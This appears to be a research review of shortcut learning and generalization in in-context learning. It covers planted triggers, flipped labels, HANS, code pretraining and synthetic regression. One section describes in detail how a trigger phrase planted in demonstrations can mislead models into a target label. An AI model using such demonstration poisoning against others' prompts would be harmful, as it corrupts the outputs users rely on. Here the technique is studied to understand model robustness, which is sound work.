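Review: I would happily see it again. This is a shortcut. Sentiment: positive
Review: Two wasted hours. Sentiment: negative
Review: A dull film with a lazy script. This is a shortcut. Sentiment:
```

The right answer is "negative", but two rules fit the four demonstrations equally well: judging the tone, or answering "positive" whenever the extra sentence appears. Only the usual meaning of the label words favors the first rule. A model that ignored the demonstrations and relied on that meaning alone would pass, so the test partly measures how much a model uses the demonstrations.

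All the triggered queries have the other label, so a model that always followed the trigger would score 0%, not 50%. Tang and colleagues also ran two controls. Accuracy changed by less than 5 points in nearly every case when the trigger was only in the demonstrations, and by less than 4 when it was only in the queries. A large drop therefore requires the trigger in both places.

### Accuracy drops by model size

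The models were two sizes of GPT-2 and four of OPT. The main tests used two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and MR), a set of product reviews (CR), and OLID, a set of social media posts labelled as offensive or not. Each prompt had four demonstrations, with the trigger at the end of the text. The word trigger was "movie" (the paper also gives it as "water"), and the sentence trigger was the one in the example. These are OPT's averages over the four datasets, calculated from the published scores:

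| OPT model | Clean queries | Drop with word trigger | Accuracy left | Drop with sentence trigger | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 84.1 | 8.8 | 75.3 | 29.6 | 54.5 |
| 2.7B | 82.7 | 5.4 | 77.3 | 30.9 | 51.9 |
| 6.7B | 86.8 | 9.4 | 77.4 | 29.5 | 57.3 |
| 13B | 90.0 | 18.9 | 71.1 | 32.9 | 57.1 |

With the word trigger, the 13B model loses twice as much accuracy as the 6.7B model and ends up less accurate than any of the smaller models. Scale hurts here whichever measure is used, but the whole effect comes from the step from 6.7B to 13B, since the three smaller models show no trend. With the sentence trigger, every model loses about 30 points, or 34 to 37% of its accuracy. On the product reviews, the 13B model loses the least.

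Tang and colleagues see the same trend in GPT-2, where the word trigger lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 1 point on average and the larger one's by 34. However, the smaller model was at chance on clean reviews, so it had little accuracy to lose. A comparison between model families suggests the opposite trend. GPT2-large is smaller than any of the OPT models and classified only 63% of clean SST-2 reviews correctly, yet its SST-2 accuracy fell by 51 points, far more than OPT-13B's.

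The paper also claims that larger models are more vulnerable in information extraction, but its results for OPT don't support this. In one task, the model had to copy a director's name from a text. The trigger marked the director in the demonstrations and an actor in the query. When the trigger was a word, it lowered OPT's accuracy by 15.6 points at 1.3B parameters and by 6.6 points at 13B, while accuracy on clean queries stayed between 80 and 83%.

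A trigger at the end reduced performance the most, and one in a random position reduced it the least. In prompts with eight demonstrations, a trigger in just one of them caused a larger drop than a trigger in four, which is hard to explain if models count how often the trigger and the label coincide. Selecting the demonstrations that worked best on clean data didn't help. Writing style also worked as a trigger, with models learning to associate Shakespearean English with a label.

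More demonstrations generally made the drop smaller. The drop was largest with two demonstrations for the three smaller OPT models and with four for the 13B model. Because the main comparison used four, it measured the 13B model's largest drop, but drops somewhat below the maximum for the smaller models.

### Other evidence on size and shortcuts

Song, Li and colleagues (2024) conclude in their survey, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, that larger models are more prone to shortcuts, and they cite five studies, including the one just discussed. They distinguish "instinctive" shortcuts, which a model brings from training, from "acquired" ones, which it picks up from the demonstrations. Several of the five studies concern instinctive shortcuts. One is about how often terms occur in the pre-training data, and another is about models that answer multiple-choice items without seeing the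 question. Neither shows that a larger model is easier to mislead with a cue in its prompt.

Another of the five, *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), tests six kinds of shortcut, mainly in inference. Three of them are the wrong rules from HANS, where OPT's largest model did better than the smaller ones. The effect of size therefore isn't settled even within one kind of shortcut.

Hindsight neglect, a task about whether a bet was worth taking, is more similar to the trigger experiment. Suppose a bet has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20. Its expected value is −$88, so taking it was a mistake even if the player won. In every demonstration, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model can answer them all correctly from the outcome alone. The query describes a bad bet that won or a good one that lost.

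According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models score near chance on this task at low training compute and fall below chance at around 10²² training operations. Training compute grows with the amount of data as well as with model size, so the drop is not purely an effect of size. But as with the triggers, more capable models learned the misleading rule and weaker ones learned nothing.

The decline did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested PaLM on tasks on which larger models had done worse. With one added example, accuracy stayed flat or fell and then rose again as the model grew. The example came from the test items, so it could show the model a case in which the tempting rule fails. By 2025, most of the models in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) were nearly perfect on hindsight neglect. These models differ from the earlier ones in much more than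 size, but larger models are evidently not bound to be misled by this cue.

### Flipped and unrelated labels

The shortcut tests treat learning from the demonstrations as a mistake, whereas *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) treats it as the ability being tested. Wei and colleagues swapped the labels in the demonstrations, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive", but scored the answers against the correct labels. A model that keeps to the usual meaning of the words therefore scores above 50%, and one that follows the demonstrations scores below it.

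With 16 demonstrations per label, small models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%; reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. GPT-3 fell only to about chance, even at 175 billion parameters, so it stopped relying on the labels' usual meanings without adopting the new ones.

The second test replaced the ordinary labels with the unrelated words "Foo" and "Bar". This made small models much less accurate but reduced large models' accuracy only a little. Large models also gained more from extra demonstrations. On RTE and the hate speech data, two earlier Codex models performed at chance, while code-davinci-002 scored over 80%.

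Training matters as well as size. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, or fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions. Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points on unrelated labels and nearly matched PaLM-62B. But no Flan-PaLM model went below chance on flipped labels, even at 540 billion parameters. Instruction tuning helped the models learn new labels but made them less likely to override the usual meaning of familiar ones.

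Later papers disagree about how large a model must be to follow flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models can't do it with demonstrations alone, and cites evidence that even hundreds of examples are often not enough. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks such as hate speech detection. The required size seems to depend on the task and the type of model, as it did with "Foo" and "Bar" on RTE and the hate speech data.

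### One trait with opposite effects

If larger models learn more readily from the prompt, that would explain both why they follow flipped labels and why a planted trigger can mislead them. Song and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models make better use of demonstrations to learn new input-label mappings, so shortcuts in those demonstrations affect them more. A theory from 2024 attributes the difference to larger models attending to more features. Learning more from the prompt helps when a user defines "positive" as a positive test result, because the model has to drop the word's usual meaning, but it can hurt when the user wants the usual meaning and the positive examples all happen to end with the same signature.

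A simple model shows where this explanation needs help. Let a be the pull of a label's usual meaning on the answer, and let b be the pull of whatever the demonstrations teach about a feature. The model gives the reversed answer, or the one that the trigger suggests, when:

$$\text{flipped labels: } b_{\text{tone}} > a \qquad\qquad \text{planted trigger: } b_{\text{trigger}} > a + b_{\text{tone}}$$

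With unrelated labels, a is zero, so the prediction depends only on the demonstrations. Stronger learning from the prompt is enough to produce the reversal, but not to make a model follow the trigger, because the same demonstrations also teach it that tone matters. A model is misled only if it learns more about the trigger than about the tone, so the trigger would never override the tone if size raised both b terms equally. A large model could therefore follow flipped labels and still resist triggers, and the flipped-label results don't imply that scale makes shortcuts worse.

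### Correct demonstrations that hurt small models more

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the demonstrations but kept every label correct. For example, they turned "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (positive) into "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (negative). Each prompt had 32 demonstrations and an explicit instruction to judge sentiment, and the team drew 100 sets of demonstrations.

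They tested both original and edited queries, which allows the same crossed comparison as in Hosseini and colleagues' tests: the gap is the average matched score minus the average mismatched one. In this table, each heading gives the demonstrations first and the queries second:

| Model | Original → original | Edited → original | Original → edited | Edited → edited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
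| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 56.9 | 48.0 | 88.7 | 41.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 100.0 | 97.3 | 46.0 | 60.3 | 8.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | 100.0 | 87.6 | 45.3 | 74.3 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.9 | 66.0 | 62.6 | 85.6 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 96.8 | 92.1 | 47.5 | 71.7 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6 | 98.2 | 90.8 | 87.0 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 37.3 | 99.2 | 31.0 |
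| Qwen2.5 72B | 100.0 | 99.6 | 80.2 | 99.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 99.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 28.8 | −0.4 |
| Gemma-4 4B | 100.0 | 94.6 | 41.4 | 84.8 | 24.4 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100.0 | 92.1 | 39.2 | 15.8 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 92.0 | 46.1 | 93.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 99.4 | 96.7 | 99.8 | 1.9 |

Qiu and colleagues base their conclusion about size on the first two columns. With original queries, editing the demonstrations lowered Llama-2-7B's score by 43 points, Llama-3.1-8B's by 33 and Gemma-4-2B's by 17. The largest model in most families lost less than a point. Llama-2 is the exception, because its 13B model lost fewer points than the 70B one. The models that had lost the most lost far less when neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" replaced the reviews, so the content of the edited reviews caused most of the drop.

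The third column is the usual out-of-distribution test, with ordinary demonstrations and unusual queries, and most models failed it. Llama-2-7B labelled 93.6% of the edited sentences correctly without demonstrations, but 48.0% with 32 correct demonstrations that used original sentences. Only the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models were nearly perfect.

In those two families the gap is around zero or negative in the smallest model, 24 to 28 points in the middle one, and under 2 in the largest. The 2B models have no gap because they can't label the edited sentences even when the demonstrations match, just as the smallest OPT models had almost no gap on HANS. Qwen2.5 doesn't fit this pattern, since its 32B model has the widest gap in its family. The test set is also small, probably 110 sentences, since the scores without demonstrations are all multiples of 1/110.

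In two other tasks, the demonstrations contained distracting material but their answers were unchanged. On the hard problems of a logic benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B lost 10.2% of its accuracy and the 70B model lost 7.1%, but the losses were nearly equal in percentage points, at 5.9 and 5.3. On complex math problems with irrelevant numbers in the demonstrations, Llama-2-7B fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B and 70B models lost nothing. On simple problems with such numbers in the demonstrations, the 70B model lost 6.4 points and the 13B model lost none.

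### Why the two sets of results can differ

The edited reviews also contain a misleading cue. If most of them resemble the example, they pair a word like "wonderful" with the label "negative". A model that overlooks "can't" would process the prompt as if its labels were flipped, and it may reverse its answers to ordinary queries as well. Qiu and colleagues give a similar explanation. For a model that takes the negation into account, the labels are ordinary and there is nothing to reverse.

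On this reading, larger models can follow flipped labels and still be robust to edited reviews. In the flipped prompts, the labels are wrong however the text is interpreted, so learning from the demonstrations means reversing the labels. Better language understanding removes the conflict in the edited prompts, but not in prompts with a planted trigger, because the trigger does predict the label in every demonstration where it occurs. Understanding those reviews well helps only if the model relies on their tone rather than the trigger.

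The models differ too. Tang and colleagues used models without instruction tuning, with four demonstrations and at most 13 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues used instruction-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters and 32 demonstrations. The Flan-PaLM results suggest that instruction tuning alone could make a model keep to the usual meaning of "positive". Neither team ran the other's test, so the results could still conflict if both tests were run on the same models. Planting triggers in prompts for Gemma-4 at 2B, 4B and 31B would check this directly.

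The effect of position is also less general than the trigger experiments suggest. When Qiu and colleagues edited 28 of the 32 demonstrations, Llama-2-7B did worst (58.1%) with the edited ones nearest the query, but Llama-3.1-8B did worst (85.2%) with them at the start.

### Explanations in the prompt

One possible remedy is to show the model why each label is right. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes how step-by-step reasoning had reversed the downward trend on several tasks in the collection that includes hindsight neglect. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) go further and give each demonstration an argument for every possible label, followed by the correct label. The model then writes an argument for each possible label of the query and picks the label with the most convincing argument.

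They used eight demonstrations and tested five models. This table compares accuracy on SNLI, the inference dataset that supplied the demonstrations, with the average on HANS and three other challenge sets (the gaps come from unrounded scores):

| Model | Ordinary demonstrations | Gap | With explanations for every label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 → 80.0 | 10.9 | 90.3 → 83.4 | 6.8 |
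| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 89.8 → 81.8 | 8.0 | 82.7 → 82.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 87.2 → 75.2 | 12.0 | 84.0 → 81.9 | 2.1 |
| Phi-4-14B | 85.5 → 75.3 | 10.2 | 80.5 → 80.2 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 59.6 → 67.0 | −7.5 | 66.1 → 72.2 | −6.1 |

Every model did better on the challenge sets, but the gap also narrowed partly because scores on SNLI fell. Gemini-1.5-Pro's gap disappeared because it lost 7 points on SNLI and gained only 1 on the challenge sets. For Phi-4, about half of the narrowing came from better scores on the challenge sets. Honda and Oka suspect that SNLI scores fell because the model-written explanations don't quite follow the labelling conventions of the original data.

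They also report that stronger models benefit more, because the method depends on good reasoning. Their scores support this only weakly. Averaged over their eight out-of-distribution sets, the gain was 6.6 points for Gemini-2.0-Flash, 4.8 for GPT-4o, 4.5 for Phi-4, 3.1 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and 1.9 for Gemini-1.5-Pro. On PAWS, explanations raised four models' scores by 5 to 8 points and lowered DeepSeek-R1-8B's by 7.

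No two of the models are different sizes of the same design, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of size. GPT-4o wrote the explanations in every prompt, so the smaller models had help from a stronger one. The experiment also doesn't show whether explanations would stop a model from following a planted cue, because the demonstrations didn't contain one.

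## Models trained on different data

Larger models usually also differ from smaller ones in their training, which may account for part of the apparent effect of size. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, compared ten models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families and concluded that pre-training data and training method explain more of the differences between models than size does. The paper gives good reasons to doubt that size is enough to close the gap. It credits computer code more than any other kind of data, but its evidence for code is weaker because no two of its models differ only in the code they were trained on.

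### Two rules that fit the same demonstrations

In the main task, the model turns a statement into a yes-or-no question. It sees eight demonstrations like this one:

```
The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn.
Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?
```

At least two rules fit the demonstrations. One moves the main clause's auxiliary verb ("have") to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules move the same word in every demonstration and every ID query. In the OOD queries, an auxiliary from another clause comes before the main clause's auxiliary, so only the main-clause rule works. A model that always moved the first auxiliary would score 100% on ID queries and 0% on OOD queries.

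Most of the actual errors followed neither rule. The models tended to move the auxiliary without "not", wherever it stood:

| OOD query | Right first word | First auxiliary | Auxiliary without "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks. | Haven't | Have | Have |
| The unicorn that hasn't entertained the newts has observed the yak. | Has | Hasn't | Has |

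The demonstrations don't suggest this third rule, since half of their verbs are negative. Mueller and colleagues suspect a general bias towards more frequent word forms. If they are right, part of the OOD failure comes from pre-training and has little to do with the ambiguous demonstrations. The scoring checks only the first word, so a model with this bias gets the second query right for the wrong reason. If half of the queries were like that one, the model would score 50% without using sentence structure.

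A second task is to change sentences from past to present tense. "The yak upon my ravens entertained her zebras" needs "entertains", because the subject is "yak", but a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun, "ravens", writes "entertain". On this task, most errors did follow the expected word-position rule.

### Size, code and everything else

Eight of the ten models did well on ID queries. The exceptions were text-davinci-001, the paper's only GPT-3 model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the eight, OOD accuracy varied a lot, and the order didn't follow size. These are the paper's estimates for the models that matter most to the argument, with the amount of code worked out from the other two columns:

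| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Share of code | Code tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 175B | 400B | unknown | unknown |
| code-davinci-002 | unknown | 500B | 20% | 100B |
| PaLM | 540B | 780B | 5% | 39B |
| Llama 2 | 70B | 2,000B | 4% | 80B |
| CodeLlama | 34B | 2,500B | 20% | 500B |

Llama 2 and CodeLlama generalized better than PaLM, which has about 8 times as many parameters as Llama 2 and 16 times as many as CodeLlama. CodeLlama has half as many parameters as Llama 2, but it generalized better on question formation and about as well on tense. The GPT-3.5 models, which Mueller and colleagues take to be the size of GPT-3, generalized better than text-davinci-001.

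That last comparison is the weakest, because the paper's table has a question mark for the size of every GPT-3.5 model and text-davinci-001 had not learned the task even in distribution. Its poor OOD score is therefore little evidence of how a distribution shift affects it.

The evidence that training on code helps is that code-davinci-002 did better than every other GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 model. Only GPT-4 matched it, and OpenAI has published little about GPT-4's training. Mueller and colleagues suggest that code may help because it contains nested structures and requires a model to track values over long stretches.

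However, Llama 2 beat PaLM even though code made up a slightly smaller share of its training data. It was trained on about twice as much code, but also on two and a half times as much text overall. CodeLlama differs from Llama 2 in its instruction tuning as well as its code training, and Mueller and colleagues chose that CodeLlama variant because it did best in preliminary runs. They also had to compress Llama 2's weights to 4 bits each to fit the model on one GPU. Each score is based on 100 queries and is uncertain by up to 5 points. Code training isn't sufficient either, since CodeGen was trained on code and still failed on SCAN and CFQ.

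The paper also lacks a same-family comparison, because it uses only the largest PaLM and the largest Llama 2. It shows that a smaller model can generalize better than a larger one, but not how much size would help if the training data stayed fixed. The smaller models had far more training data, which could even hide a benefit of size.

According to earlier work the paper cites, small pre-trained models reach nearly 100% out-of-distribution accuracy on these tasks after fine-tuning, and larger and deeper models tend to rely more on sentence structure. So models far smaller than PaLM can represent the right rule, even if a few demonstrations don't always elicit it, as with OPT on HANS.

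### HANS without a clear winner

Mueller and colleagues also tested all ten models on HANS, using eight MNLI demonstrations and 100 queries for each combination of wrong rule and label. The table below averages scores over the three rules for queries where the rule gives the right answer, but lists each rule separately for queries where it fails. It also gives averages over all 600 queries. In the last column, the demonstrations included a written analysis of the two sentences.

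| Model | Rules work | Lexical overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails | All | All, with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 58 | 86 | 76 | 85 | 70.0 | 50.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | 92 | 99 | 70 | 74 | 86.5 | 78.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72 | 98 | 86 | 88 | 81.2 | 77.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 97 | 99 | 50 | 61 | 83.7 | 73.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 82 | 27 | 9 | 60.7 | 8.8 |
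| GPT-4 | 97 | 94 | 48 | 49 | 80.5 | 77.5 |
| PaLM | 98 | 97 | 57 | 27 | 79.0 | 77.0 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 78 | 36 | 3 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Llama 2 | 94 | 99 | 78 | 27 | 80.8 | 74.3 |
| CodeLlama | 89 | 96 | 56 | 55 | 78.8 | 73.3 |

PaLM, Llama 2 and CodeLlama are within about two points of each other, although their sizes range from 34 to 540 billion parameters. Either size adds little here, or the Llama models' larger training sets make up for their smaller size.

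Training on code makes no consistent difference. CodeLlama does much better than Llama 2 on examples where the constituent rule fails, but much worse on examples where the subsequence rule fails. code-davinci-002 has the best average, but its lead over text-davinci-003 is small enough to be noise.

A model can also score high on cases where a rule fails because it tends to answer No. For example, text-davinci-001 scored high on those cases but got only 58% right where the answer was Yes.

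The prompt matters about as much as the model. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, code-davinci-002 scored 42% on examples where the constituent rule fails, compared with 74% here.

### Instruction tuning and human feedback

Mueller and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps models generalize, especially when it uses examples written by people. On HANS, the pairs of models that come closest to isolating the effect of instruction tuning don't support this. PaLM and Flan-PaLM have the same size and pre-training, but Flan-PaLM scored 10 points lower overall. On the examples where the rules fail, it averaged 39%, compared with 60% for PaLM. According to the paper, text-davinci-002 is an instruction-tuned version of code-davinci-002. It scored 5 points lower than code-davinci-002 on HANS and also generalized less well in the sentence transformations.

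However, Flan-PaLM answers Yes more often than PaLM, while text-davinci-002 answers No more often than code-davinci-002. Instruction tuning may have changed each model's bias towards Yes or No more than how it processes the sentences.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. On the transformation tasks, the paper's example of an RLHF model, text-davinci-003, did at least as well ID as the other GPT-3.5 models but consistently worse OOD than models fine-tuned on human demonstrations, so its gap was wider. Mueller and colleagues call this finding preliminary and ask for tests of RLHF across designs and sizes. I would not put much weight on it, since it rests on one model whose training OpenAI has described only in outline. The HANS results don't confirm a general harm either, since text-davinci-003 was worse than text-davinci-002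 where the rules fail but better where they work, and slightly better overall.

### Written-out reasoning

The same paper tested two kinds of chain-of-thought prompt. In the verbal kind, each demonstration describes the sentence's structure before giving the answer. In the code kind, a few lines of Python store parts of the sentence, such as the subject and the main verb phrase, as variables and then combine them.

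For question formation, these prompts tended to raise ID accuracy but not OOD accuracy, which widened the gap. For tense, the verbal prompt lowered both scores about equally, and the code prompt lowered only the OOD score. Someone who tuned a prompt on ID queries alone could easily pick one that fails to improve OOD accuracy or lowers it.

On HANS, the written analysis lowered the overall score of every model except Flan-PaLM. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 9%, far below chance on both labels, so it probably failed to give a usable answer most of the time. Most of the other models that declined did so on examples where the rules fail. A possible reason is that the analysis in the paper's sample demonstration points out that the two sentences have the same agent and object, which could draw attention to their overlap.

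Models with higher OOD accuracy also tended to reason better. In the code prompts, Mueller and colleagues measured how often the model filled in the variables correctly, which correlated with OOD accuracy at 0.71. How often the final answer matched the model's own variables correlated equally strongly. These correlations don't show whether better reasoning causes higher OOD accuracy or the reverse.

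At least one model also relied on familiar grammatical terms in the code prompt. Replacing names such as `main_subject` with invented words such as `wug` lowered code-davinci-002's score from 97% to 76%, but GPT-4's only from 97% to 96%. With misleading names, such as `main_object` for the main verb phrase, code-davinci-002 fell from 98% to 83% and GPT-4 stayed at 97%. GPT-4 evidently inferred from the demonstrations what each variable stood for, much as large models did better with the labels "Foo" and "Bar".

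### Changing only the amount of code

Hosseini and colleagues had asked for models that match in size and amount of training and differ only in their data. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen built such a set for *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024). Petty and Linzen had also worked on the paper with Mueller.

They pre-trained models of 374 million parameters on mixtures of web text and GitHub code. In one series, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced between 0 and 90% of the text with code. In the other, they kept 132 billion tokens of text and added code, up to half of the data. They trained on each mixture with five random seeds. Because they then fine-tuned the models on compositional tasks, the experiment tests the effect of the pre-training data but does not test in-context learning.

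Code helped when the output was a formal language. In a version of COGS with simpler notation, the fitted trend in accuracy on new sentence structures rose 14.7 points from no code to all code in the first series and 16.5 points in the second. The second series stopped at half code, so its data cover only about 8 points of that rise. ID accuracy was 100% throughout, so the absolute gap shrank by as much as OOD accuracy rose. In the original COGS notation, accuracy on new structures stayed near zero for every mixture.

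Petty and colleagues found that training on code barely changed the number of outputs with balanced parentheses, so the models must have become better at working out who did what to whom, rather than just at closing brackets.

The result reversed when the output was English. The task was to turn active sentences, such as "our vultures admired her walrus above some zebra", into passive ones. Models did worse on new combinations when their pre-training data contained more code. This happened even in the series that kept the amount of English constant, where models trained on the same total amount of data, all of it text, did better.

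That partly conflicts with the earlier finding, because turning a sentence into the passive is more like question formation than COGS is. The results could both hold if code makes a model better at picking up a pattern from its prompt without improving its handling of English syntax. The benefit would then appear in ICL but not after fine-tuning. Petty and colleagues could not test this, since models of 374 million parameters are too small for advanced ICL. They also used only one model size, so they could not show whether code helps more as models grow.

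The effect of data can be much larger than a few points. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) trained models directly on question formation and on repeating statements unchanged, and varied only the mix of repeated statements. When no repeated statement had a clause between its subject and its verb, like the one in the sentence about the zebras, none of the 50 runs learned the main-clause rule. When all the repeated statements had such a clause, the models strongly favored the rule. The repeated statements thus determined how the models behaved out of distribution, even though every model reached 100% ID accuracy.

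*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a controlled test of ICL with synthetic data. Transformers are pre-trained on tasks from distributions with lighter or heavier tails, so extreme tasks are rarer or more common. ICL error is then measured on tasks drawn from a normal distribution whose center moves step by step away from zero. This design varies the training distribution directly, but it tests unfamiliar tasks in prompts where the demonstrations and queries still match, so it doesn't show whether training on code or English text helps when they don't match.

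### Training on prompts with demonstrations

Developers can also train a model to do ICL on a particular task by fine-tuning it on prompts that contain demonstrations. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrast Matters* that the choice of these demonstrations determines which prompts the model can handle afterwards.

The experiments covered four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on translation from English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian. The shift was in how closely the demonstrations resembled the query, from unrelated sentences to a near-identical one, and translation quality was measured at each level of similarity.

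Models trained with random demonstrations translated about equally well however similar the demonstrations in the prompt were to the sentence being translated. They hardly benefited from a close match, and when given one they did worse than models fine-tuned without any demonstrations. Models trained with the most similar demonstrations used close matches well but were the weakest fine-tuned models when there was none. Some of them copied translations from the prompt. Asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report into Tamil, one such model returned the Tamil for a sentence about a prison riot, which had only the word "Iraq" in common with the original.

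The remedy was to train on a mixture of prompts. Half had random demonstrations, a quarter had similar ones, and a quarter had one similar demonstration among random ones. In a tenth of the prompts of the first two kinds, a paraphrase of the query with its correct translation replaced one of the demonstrations. Models trained this way did well at all levels of similarity. Results for database queries and semantic parsing were broadly alike.

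Malu and colleagues stress the contrast between demonstrations within one prompt, but their own comparison gives this emphasis little support. Once they removed the paraphrases, a plain mixture of random and similar prompts did just as well on the tasks they checked. The highest level of similarity is also an easy test, because the prompt can contain a paraphrase of the query with the right answer.

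The drawback of random demonstrations appeared in almost all 32 combinations of model, language and test set. The models included Llamas with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, so an eightfold difference in size did not remove it. But the remedy may not carry over to new formats. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports that training models of up to 8 billion parameters on synthetic documents in the same format as its test produced an improvement limited to that format.

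## Theory and small transformers trained from scratch

Malu and colleagues controlled the prompts they fine-tuned on but not what their models had learned before that. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers (the type of neural network behind large language models) from scratch on made-up mathematical tasks. They write the program that generates all the training data, so they know which tasks and inputs are new to the model.

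Most of these experiments vary the training tasks and keep model size fixed, so they provide little direct evidence about size. They do suggest that if larger language models generalize better, the reason may be their training data, which is often more varied, rather than their size.

### Learning a linear function from the prompt

The standard setup comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* For each prompt, a program draws a hidden vector w of 20 numbers and a series of inputs x, also vectors of 20 numbers, from a standard normal distribution. The label of an input is y = w · x, the weighted sum of its coordinates. The model sees

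$$x_1,\; y_1,\; x_2,\; y_2,\; \dots,\; x_k,\; y_k,\; x_{\text{query}}$$

and has to output w · x for the query. Every prompt has a new w, which the model must infer from the demonstrations. The main model has the same design as GPT-2 and 9.5 million parameters, but it has never seen any text.

Ordinary least squares, the usual method for fitting a linear function, recovers w exactly from 20 demonstrations because w has 20 unknowns. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40. Memorizing the training vectors can't explain this, because even the best match among the 32 million different vectors w used in training would leave an error of about 0.2.

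Garg and colleagues then changed the prompts without retraining the model:

| Change to the prompt | Error after 40 demonstrations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| All inputs lie in a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.0006 |
| Each coordinate keeps one sign in all demonstrations, but not in the query | 0.004 |
| w halved / doubled | 0.0008 / 0.0016 |
| w divided by 3 / multiplied by 3 | 0.0012 / 0.028 |
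| Inputs halved / doubled | 0.013 / 0.043 |
| Inputs divided by 3 / multiplied by 3 | 0.30 / 0.58 |

The third row is the only one in which the query comes from a different source than the demonstrations. The paper concludes that this mismatch doesn't affect the model. The error is tiny in absolute terms but about seven times the ordinary error, so the answer again depends on whether one measures the gap in absolute or relative terms.

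The model does worst on rescaled inputs. When the inputs are a third of their usual size, its error is 0.30, whereas always predicting zero would give an error of only 1/9 (0.11) if the paper's error formula applies unchanged to this test. When the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, the model performs about as well as least squares for the first 10 demonstrations and then stops improving.

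This is also one of the few such studies that vary model size. Garg and colleagues trained models with 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters on problems with 10 to 50 dimensions. In most cases, larger models had considerably lower errors on prompts with uneven inputs or with the sign mismatch, even where the ordinary error had barely changed in absolute terms. That favors scale, although an ordinary error close to zero could still have shrunk by a large factor. Size made no clear difference for rescaled inputs. With noisy labels, the 1.2-million-parameter model was already almost as good as least squares. The results for the sign mismatch and uneven inputs varied a lot between training runs at 30 or more dimensions, with only three runs per setting.

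### When in-distribution accuracy doesn't predict the rest

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, prove that when labels have no noise, least squares is the best possible predictor on the training distribution, so any network with enough capacity and data should approach it there. But on prompts that were very rare in training, the training objective hardly constrains a network's predictions, so they depend on its architecture and on how training went.

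One study compared transformers with set-based networks, which average the summaries of the demonstrations and so ignore their order. This suits linear regression, where the order of the demonstrations doesn't matter. The training inputs were vectors of 10 numbers centered on 0. In the tests, every coordinate was centered on 2 (the mild shift) or 4 (the severe shift).

The transformers outperformed the set-based networks in distribution. Under the mild shift, the transformers' performance declined gradually, while the set-based networks became erratic. Under the severe shift, neither could learn from the prompt. The shifts also lengthen the input vectors, by a factor of about 2.2 in the mild case and 4.1 in the severe one, so these failures may have the same cause as the trouble Garg and colleagues' model had with inputs multiplied by 3.

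For both types of network, the ranking by ID performance did not predict the OOD ranking. This is a problem for effective robustness, which has no baseline if ID performance doesn't predict OOD performance. The networks differed in depth (4 to 26 layers for the set-based ones, 12 and 16 for the transformers), but Ahuja and Lopez-Paz don't report that deeper ones were more robust.

### Fitting a familiar function to an unfamiliar task

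While these shifts keep the rule linear, Wang and colleagues changed the rule itself. They trained separate models on linear functions, quadratic functions (weighted sums of the squared coordinates) and small neural networks, then tested each model on all three. For comparison, they fitted a function of the kind each model had trained on to the demonstrations directly.

With enough demonstrations, each transformer's error was about the same as the fitted function's. A model trained on linear functions therefore finds a good linear fit to a quadratic prompt. Its error also rose sharply when the number of demonstrations equaled the number of dimensions, as happens in linear regression (double descent).

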